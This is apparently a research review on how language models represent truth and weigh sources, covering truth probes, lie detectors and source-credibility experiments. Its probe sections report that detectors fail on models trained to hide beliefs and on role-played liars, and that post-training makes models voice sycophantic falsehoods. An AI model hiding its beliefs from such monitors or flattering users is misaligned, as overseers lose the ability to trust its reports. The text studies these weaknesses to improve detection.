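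Models trained to respond to a cue may not respond in the way its wording suggests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave models a new "quarantine" word and then trained them on unsafe examples under system prompts that contained it. On familiar tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with the quarantine cue. Negated versions of the instruction often still elicited the behaviour, which suggests that the models responded to the word more than to the sentence around it.

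There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Pretraining text contains many debunkings, so a model should already have plenty of evidence that claims labelled "false" tend to be false. That evidence let it recognize the warnings when asked, but didn't keep it from learning the claims during finetuning. The effect of the random tags was also small, and the model still learned from definitions with the unreliable tag. A warning that has proved reliable might therefore weaken a belief without preventing it.

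An experiment could settle much of this by training a model on two groups of documents that carry equally strong warnings in different words. In the first stage, other texts would refute the claims under one warning and confirm the claims under the other. The researchers would then train the model on new claims under each warning, with no other evidence, and compare how often it believed them when the warnings were removed.

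## What truth probes find inside models

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its answers, whereas truth probes use its activations. If models track a claim's standing, their activations should contain some trace of it. But it is hard to know what a probe has detected, because the true statements researchers use are usually also widely accepted and often repeated.

### How to build a probe

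In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes for Llama 2 models from simple statements. Each city in their main dataset appeared twice, once with the right country and once with a wrong one, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China." They gave the model one statement at a time and recorded its activations at the full stop, in a layer near the middle of the network.

To find this position, they ran a model on a prompt about whether Toronto is in Canada and saved its activations. Then they pasted those activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto. Pasting them at the end of the sentence pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true", so the activations there probably summarize the whole statement.

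The probe itself needs only two averages:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average activations for the true and the false statements, and $\theta$ is the direction from one to the other. For a new statement, $x$ is its activations minus the average for its topic, and $p(x)$ is the probe's score between 0 and 1.

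Real models have thousands of activations at each position, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model produces these:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 2 | 1 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | 0 | 1 |
| Lima is in France (false) | 0 | 3 |

The averages are (2, 2) and (0, 2), so $\theta$ is (2, 0). The second activation varies with the city and drops out. The same probe can score statements on a new topic, such as Spanish vocabulary. If "'carne' means 'meat'" gives (0.5, 3) after centering, the score is $\sigma(2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 3) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If "'carne' means 'goat'" gives (−0.6, 3), the score is $\sigma(-1.2) \approx 0.23$.

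Testing on a new topic matters because a probe trained on cities could learn something that only works for geography. Marks and Tegmark's probes often worked on new topics. After training on statements about cities and their negations, a probe classified negated statements about Spanish words with 96% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the wording of the same statements, without activations, and it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

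Other transfers failed badly. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on statements like "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly. The figure was 55% in the larger model. A score of 7% means the probe had learned a feature, such as a large first number, that goes with truth in the first set and falsehood in the second. The wording-only classifier scored 0% on the same test, presumably for a similar reason.

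Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They added $\theta$ to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, then had the model label each statement as true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the average verdict switches completely, the direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model. These scores are good evidence that the direction affects the verdict. But a direction fitted to probable and improbable text containing no facts scored 0.70 and 0.54, so a large effect doesn't show that a direction represents truth.

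### Early probes and what they learned instead

Azaria and Mitchell had introduced the approach earlier in 2023. They trained small neural networks, or probes, on a model's activations for 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The probes classified scientific statements as true or false with 81 to 83% accuracy. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. Adding the original statements and some other negated ones to the training set raised it to only 53 to 60%.

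Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needed no labels, which would be useful when people don't know the answers themselves. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a question with each of its possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^{+}$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^{-}$). It then looks for a probe that minimizes

$$\big[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}),\,p(x^{-})\}^2.$$

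The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. A probe that gives 0.5 to both answers has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. CCS often classified answers with over 80% accuracy, but it reached only 62% in GPT-J, the one model in the study with the design that most chat models now use. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, CCS scored between 50 and 57%. Many of their probes reached a low loss by detecting the word "not".

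*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can't single out truth. A probe can get zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, so the two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

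They then showed that this happens in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, about the sentiment of movie reviews, and inserted a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, a character described as an expert whom everyone agreed with and copied. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment.

The same thing happened when Farquhar and colleagues ended the prompts with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The methods found whichever feature was most prominent. Alice's expertise may have had nothing to do with the result, so it does not establish that reputation displaces evidence inside the model. They add that the probe might only detect whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

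Another of their experiments avoids that problem. In it, Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, but she has not yet answered the current question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong answer she would give. Word matching can't explain this, but a probe that reversed its output for every text about a company would give the same result. The other two unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

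### Truth or acceptance

Probes trained with labels avoided these distractions, since logistic regression worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labels leave a deeper problem, because researchers can label a statement confidently only if hardly anyone disputes it. The true statements in a dataset are therefore also the ones that people commonly believe, textbooks assert and scientists accept. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

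Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from what is "commonly believed". Ravfogel and colleagues, who used a toy world to show how such a direction can arise in training, describe what models encode as consistency with the majority of the training examples. SDF provides some support for this view, since training a model on documents that repeat a plausible falsehood can make its activations for that falsehood much like those for facts from pretraining. On this interpretation, a truth probe already roughly measures a claim's standing, at least for simple facts.

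### Repairs

Researchers have had more success with the problem of negation. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained it with two directions. Their model of the activations $a_{ij}$ for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ is

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both cases, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains "not".

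A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. A true negated statement lies at $t_G - t_P$ from its average, so its score is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, the score is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. This would explain why the early probes did worse than chance. Researchers can estimate $t_G$ separately by training on both kinds of statement. *Social Priors* (2026) did this for Qwen3-32B and separated true from false statements perfectly, with or without negation. Without refitting, the same direction reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on new statements in 15 models, and finetuning did not degrade it. However, at a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements as true, it typically recognized only half of the true ones.

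Other papers have tested how well the truth direction generalizes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) looked for one boundary that works across many datasets, because probes trained on one or a few might rely on accidental features. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such directions reliable mainly for recalling facts. They became unreliable when a model had to compute intermediate results to judge a statement, and early layers seemed to capture superficial features. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concluded that models' internal separation of true from false depends on superficial resemblance.

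*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles some of these findings by proposing that models have both general and subject-specific truth directions. In its experiments, the general direction was useful for detecting falsehoods across subjects, but the specific ones had more influence on what the model wrote. Post-training moved the model's representations of sycophantic falsehoods further from those of other falsehoods, so a probe trained on plain facts might not detect when a model says something false to agree with its user.

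### Familiar falsehoods and invented cities

A probe could also be responding to how familiar a statement is. Marks and Tegmark ruled out the simplest version of this explanation, that the direction only measures how probable the text is. In their negated statements, probable text tends to be false, since a model gives "France" a high probability even after "Paris is not in". The correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on such statements, while the truth probes did well.

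Association with a familiar subject is harder to rule out. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model that connects Barack Obama with Chicago and therefore writes that he was born there. The researchers classed an error as driven by association if the model's predictions changed a lot when it was prevented from using the subject's name at the point where it answered. In Llama 3 8B, detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with no such association. Errors driven by association made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. Many popular myths concern familiar subjects, so probes may be least reliable on those myths.

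Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared true and false statements with two kinds that are neither. One kind comes from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The other uses names invented for the study, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. They tested 21 models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Their probe came from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) and was designed to allow for more than two categories.

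They first trained the probe to accept only true statements. Then they retrained it with the fictional or the invented statements relabeled as true, and counted how many real truths it stopped accepting. Their retraction rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{true statements accepted before and rejected after}}{\text{true statements accepted before}}.$$

It stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for treatments and 8% for definitions. Real truths therefore remained easy to identify even when the probe also had to accept made-up statements. Invented statements often caused at least as much disruption as fictional ones, but the differences were tiny and the ranking varied between subjects.

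In a second test, the researchers left the probe aside and put 100 of the statements in the prompt before asking whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The models rejected far more truths:

| Statements in the prompt | Truths about cities rejected (median) | True definitions rejected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns of real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns of fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
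| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

One explanation is that models have already learned that Bikini Bottom belongs to a cartoon, so mentioning it disturbs their other judgments less. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of other things that accompany it. The large effect of the prompts is also weak evidence that the models lost any beliefs. A model that has just read 100 invented claims may reasonably assume the questions are about an invented world, and the researchers counted "neither true nor false" as a rejection. The much lower rates for the probe don't contradict this explanation, because relabeling the probe's training data doesn't change what the model has read.

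### The speaker's beliefs

The persona hypothesis proposes that a model infers who is writing. If so, a probe might detect what that person believes to be true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three models play 15 characters who reject accepted facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers from these characters and the ordinary assistant, then checked whether earlier probes could separate the false answers from the true ones.

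Most of the probes seemed to work at first. But the false answers all came after a character's system prompt and the true ones after the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, they used a prompt describing a character who privately believed a false sum but might not say so. In a third, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it, for example by using the wrong kind of brackets.

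These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe ranked every answer the wrong way round:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Character privately believes the falsehood | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
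| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The character's belief distorted some probes' results, but instruction-following had a much larger effect. Post-trained models usually tell the truth and follow instructions at the same time, so a truth probe can easily respond to instruction-following instead of truth.

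The new probe uses the same kind of simple statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. In those examples, the false answer follows the instruction and is also more probable, so the probe can't rely on obedience or probability. Its success shows that a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about what it would say as an assistant. But the researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, and the correct answers were also the generally accepted ones, so the test separates truth from the speaker's opinion but not from consensus.

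The new probe may also have undiscovered weaknesses. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known confounders almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were merely told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

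### Ratings of news outlets

Researchers have come closest to locating standing inside a model by studying who publishes a claim. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles under the names of eight outlets, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each showed a credible, trustworthy news source, and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

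The average ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times*, or odds of about 550 to 1 in favor of "Yes", to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, or about 100 to 1 against. The order largely agreed with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets (rank correlation 0.88), though the correlation is very uncertain because it covers only eight outlets. The model rated the *Daily Mail* more highly than the site did. The four more reputable outlets had a broadsheet layout and the others a tabloid one, so layout may explain part of the gap between the two groups. But the *Daily Mail* and the *National Enquirer* had the same layout and still differed by 6.07.

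Liao and Cao's first probe separated reputable from disreputable outlets perfectly in every layer. This was suspicious because the model can have computed little about reputation by the first layer. The probe had only learned to recognize eight names. Liao and Cao replaced it with a probe that predicted the model's credibility score, and tested the new probe on an outlet missing from its training data. It worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores.

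They then checked whether the model uses this information by copying activations from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into a run on the same article from the *National Enquirer*. The share of the difference in credibility that moved with them was

$$T = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{Enquirer}}}{c_{\text{Mail}} - c_{\text{Enquirer}}},$$

where $c$ is the credibility score. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% or so of the layers. At layer 19, $T$ jumped to 0.37, and by layer 21 the model's answer had switched from "No" to "Yes". The effect began at about the same relative depth in InternVL3-8B, a model from another developer.

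Liao and Cao also adjusted the rating directly. Strengthening a feature associated with low credibility lowered the score of the *New York Times* by 3.63, and strengthening its counterpart raised that of the *National Enquirer* by 1.62. The low-credibility feature also shifted the ratings of seven outlets that weren't used to find it, though by only 61% as much. This suggests that the model has a general scale for outlets and doesn't merely store a separate rating for each.

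The quality of an article's sourcing affected the same score. Patching showed that sourcing and the outlet's name act through the same layers about equally efficiently, but the name initially changes the activations more. The outlet's reputation moved the score about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. Liao and Cao describe this as the source overriding the content, but they asked the model about the news source, so the outlet's name would naturally count for more. The experiment locates the model's rating of the publisher, and a model could have such a rating without applying it to each claim the publisher makes.

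### Standing itself, and where it came from

No one appears to have published a probe trained to recognize standing itself, with labels like "debunked", "fringe" or "consensus". Dies and colleagues name disputed claims and changing facts as subjects for future work. A probe for standing would need claims whose standing and truth differ, such as myths that most people accept and accurate findings that most people reject. It would also have to avoid the flaw in Liao and Cao's first probe, since a classifier could learn that texts labeled "debunked" contain the word "myth". The remedy von Klinski and colleagues used for obedience should work here too. The training set would include debunkings of true claims and confident endorsements of false ones, so that neither wording nor truth predicted the label.

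Even a good probe of standing would not show why a model finds a claim credible. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Patching and steering can test whether the model uses the pattern.

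These tests still measure only how the model processes a claim now. A model could produce the same activations for a claim it saw a thousand times, one it saw under a trusted outlet's name, and one that fits everything else it learned. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the standard word order, a classifier could find no trace of their random tags in the model's activations. They had to control the training text to learn that the tags mattered.

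## The same claim under different named sources

A model can rate a news outlet's credibility without using that rating when it assesses a claim. To test whether it uses the rating, researchers present the same claim and change only the named source. These experiments measure how the model uses source names in its context.

### A ranking of invented sources

Tests with real outlets and real facts are hard to interpret, because a model may have learned a newspaper's politics or memorized the right answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, therefore invented both the facts and the sources. They started with 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, and wrote equally plausible alternatives for single details, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 knowledge conflicts. Each prompt showed a model two tables that disagreed about one detail and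 asked it to choose between the values. They used tables to remove differences in prose style. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

The source preference is the change in a model's answer when the sources appear:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

Here $A$ is the value in one of the tables, $C$ is the prompt without sources, and $C'$ is the same prompt with them. Suppose a model gives the birth year 1961 a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. When the table with 1961 comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, the probability rises to 0.70. The preference for the registry is $0.70 - 0.55 = 0.15$. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for 1961. Schuster and colleagues also presented every conflict in both orders, since models often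 favor an answer because of its position.

They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All of them favored information with a source over information marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The same number produced this ranking when they could also call the question unanswerable. Most models seldom chose that option, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict.

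When two sources were of the same type, all the models tended to favor the more popular one, whether that was the newspaper with the larger circulation or the user with more followers. A person's academic title, age and gender had only weak effects.

Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't measure these preferences accurately. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger, and in 38 it was the reverse. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rated older people as more credible but favored claims from younger people when it had to resolve a conflict.

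Authority may not fully explain the government's lead. The researchers chose agencies to suit each kind of entity, such as a civil registry for a person. A registry is a good place to look up a birth date, so the models may have responded partly to the source's relevance.

### Repetition by a weak source

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side a numerical advantage over the government. They did this in three ways, which a careful reader would treat differently. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a registry is right 90% of the time, each user is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the registry and one user disagree, the odds in the registry's favor are

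$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = 6.$$

A second user who independently agrees with the first lowers the odds to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 4.$$

A second copy of the first user's statement should leave them at 6. The models did not follow this pattern:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in source preference (percentage points) |
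|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table credited to both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

Naming two users in one table had little effect on which claim the models favored, but showing a table with one user twice had a large effect. In both settings with duplicate tables, every model favored the social media claim over the government's. Repetition even made most models favor claims without a source over claims with one. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither claim had a source, so sources still had some influence.

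Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem more accurate. These models may simply tend to copy text that appears more often in the prompt. They had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that reasons first would detect the duplicate.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore finetuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repetition. A frozen copy of the model, $f_t$, served as the teacher for the trained copy, $f_s$. Training minimized

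$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_R)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far two sets of answer probabilities differ, $C'_U$ is a prompt without repetition, and $C'_R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second trains it to answer the repeated version as the teacher answers the unrepeated one.

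The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training had these effects:

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
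| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

These figures imply that repetition no longer reversed either preference, although the government's lead over a repeated social media claim was only about 2 points. A developer could also delete duplicate tables before the model sees them. However, copies on the web are rarely identical, and pages that agree may be independent evidence.

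### A speaker's nationality

Invented birth dates give a model no reason to prefer either answer, but opinions usually come with reasons, so a model could judge them without knowing who holds them. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much the named source still matters. They had o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, or an AI model. *Science Advances* published the peer-reviewed version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*,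 in November 2025.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. The models had written the statements themselves, so they may have agreed because the text resembled their own. Despite the high averages, agreement was much lower in some cases, such as Deepseek's 56% agreement with Grok's statements about Taiwan.

All four models gave the same texts lower scores when the author was named as "a person from China". Deepseek, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, averaging 6.2 points across all topics. On politics and international relations, its scores fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

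Deepseek's explanations suggest that its scores fell because the statements did not match the views expected of a Chinese author, rather than because of a general distrust of Chinese people. It gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok's score for a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was from the United States, because the statement did not match the American system.

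Germani and Spitale propose that the models infer what view someone from a given country is expected to hold, then judge the statement against that view. This would explain why the effect depends on the topic. The researchers saw no bias against Chinese authors on environmental topics, and Deepseek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese. But scores for Chinese authors also fell on public health, where the expected national view is less obvious. A model's explanation also may not reveal what determined its score.

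### The scientist and the spiritual leader

A speaker's profession can also make them seem more or less suited to a statement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) adapted an experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure New Age statements. One statement, attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader, describes exploring the cosmos "as an interface between faith and empathy". Guan's 301 participants rated the scientist 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader 3.69, although the statements were equally meaningless in both cases.

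Guan gave the same task to six models. In one format, the model answered as a human participant whose survey responses were in its prompt. In the other, it answered as itself. Guan also replaced the New Age terms with physics vocabulary such as "entropy" and "decoherence", keeping the statements meaningless. The table shows the scientist's score minus the spiritual leader's.

| Rater | New Age wording, as itself | New Age wording, as participant | Physics wording, as itself | Physics wording, as participant |
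|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not applicable | +0.64 | not applicable | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | −0.05 | +0.53 | +1.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.92 | −0.42 | −0.46 | +1.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | −0.02 | +1.02 | +0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | −0.33 | +0.97 | +1.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | −0.84 | +0.36 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.64 |

With the New Age wording, the spiritual leader scored higher than the scientist in ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, and the other two were nearly tied. With the physics wording, the scientist scored higher in ten. Most of the change came from lower scores for the spiritual leader. The scientist's scores rose in ten combinations, but never by more than 0.89 points.

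Each version used only two statements, so other wordings might give different results. The largest gaps, for Qwen and Llama answering as themselves, come from a few prompts that Guan repeated many times.

### Fit between role and content

Guan proposes that models find speakers more credible when they talk about what people in their role usually talk about. Respect for authority alone would have favored the scientist with both wordings. Germani and Spitale offer a similar explanation, with nationality in place of profession. In both experiments, the model may have judged whether the person would say such a thing rather than whether the statement was true. The word "credible" allows either reading, and a quotation about faith and empathy may seem implausible coming from a physicist.

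Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models' preference for a journal or conference depended strongly on whether it suited the paper's subject. They gave models pairs of research papers that had the same meaning but were labeled with different real venues, and asked which was better. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers, but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. General prestige still had some influence, since interdisciplinary venues such as *PNAS* ranked highly across subjects.

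The twelve models in the same study largely agreed on how to rank outlets when they had strong preferences, and larger models tended to have stronger ones. The researchers searched ten pretraining collections for documents that mentioned an outlet along with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many of these documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high, so the number of such documents doesn't explain the rankings. Two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences, so post-training has an effect.

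A model's preference for a source can also depend on how closely the name it sees resembles the source's familiar name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. If models rely on this resemblance, an impostor could gain credibility by choosing a similar name.

Neither a source's fit with the claim nor its authority fully explains the results with invented sources. The civil registry had both, while a newspaper ranked above private individuals despite having no special connection to most of the facts. A test in which an agency makes claims outside its field would help separate the two. For example, a civil registry might disagree with a local resident about the height of a bridge.

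### Someone's belief and the fact itself

To use sources well, a model has to distinguish a claim from a report that someone believes it. "Campaigners believe that aspartame causes cancer" can be true even if aspartame is harmless. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examined how well models separate facts, beliefs and knowledge. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an expanded version covering 24 models and 13,000 questions in November 2025.

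*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) found that models' answers depended on who held a belief. When a prompt said that Mary believed something, newer models (GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later) were only 1.6% less accurate if her belief was false than if it was true. When the user said "I believe that...", these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one.

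In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), study lead James Zou gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When the user asks what fraction they believe people use, the model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering. Zou attributes this to an incomplete model of the user. The good results with Mary suggest another explanation, that a model may be able to separate belief from fact but have learned in post-training to correct users who state a falsehood, which is almost the opposite of sycophancy.

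A study of activations supports the idea that models can make the distinction. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of a model's activations from one prompt into another to find which parts controlled its answer.

One part, called a value slot, carried the color. A slot found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the cup's real color, with 89 to 95% of the effect. The slot therefore did not mark the color as a belief or a fact. A separate part, active where the model processes the question, determined whether the answer would come from Anna's belief or from reality. This arrangement appeared in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models. In a related test of what a character could have seen, three models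 with 7 billion parameters succeeded, while three with 3 billion did not succeed reliably.

If models handle other claims this way, they could keep a report of what campaigners believe separate from the facts without attaching a permanent label to the claim. The separation would then depend on how the model interprets the question. The experiment doesn't show this, because the prompt stated the cup's real color and the model never had to judge whether Anna's belief was credible.

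### When a source should count

A source is evidence if knowing who made a claim helps predict whether the claim is true, beyond what the text already shows. By this standard, a model is right to prefer a registry's record of an invented birth date, because it has no other evidence. An author's nationality is poor evidence about whether Taiwan should be independent, especially when the text includes the argument. A Chinese author who disagrees with the official view may deserve closer attention. Neither speaker makes Guan's meaningless statements true, so models shouldn't be expected to match the human preference for the scientist.

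Reliance on journal names is harder to judge, because a medical journal's name is a useful guide to the quality of its research, but less useful once a reader has the whole paper. Khan and colleagues studied a similar case using news about 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Models picked one article per event, and their choices shifted noticeably when the researchers swapped the outlets' names. The models chose stories with a right-leaning perspective more often when those stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased the preference. Dai, Cao and colleagues, in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, likewise found that models tend to cite left-leaning outlets. A preference for outlets with better reporting could be reasonable, but a model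 that chooses by name will miss a good article from an outlet it ranks low.

Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Interest groups can capture institutions, and members of a marginalized group may know more about their own circumstances than an official body does. A source's record on similar claims is therefore better evidence than its type, but it is unclear how similar the claims must be.

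Guan tested this in an imaginary village where one forecaster had predicted the river's level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. The models then rated the truth of explanations for local events on a scale from 0 to 100. A recurring fever, for example, might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. The influence of the record is

$$D = C_{\text{strong}} - C_{\text{weak}},$$

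where $C$ is the rating when the better or the worse forecaster endorses the explanation. In five of the six models, $D$ was 18 to 30 points for natural causes but no more than 6 for spirits. One reason might be that the models gave spirits almost no chance to begin with. But when Guan placed the models in a village where spirits were taken to exist, the gap remained in four of the five. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, $D$ was 26.9 for natural causes and 6.3 for spirits, even though the two kinds of explanation started with similar ratings.

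$D$ for natural causes also fell by about 5 to 18 points in every model when the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, even though the forecasting record was the same. Considering how someone made correct forecasts is reasonable before trusting them on other subjects. But forecasting a river well is only weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers, so the models may have given too much credit to natural causes as well as being strict about spirits.

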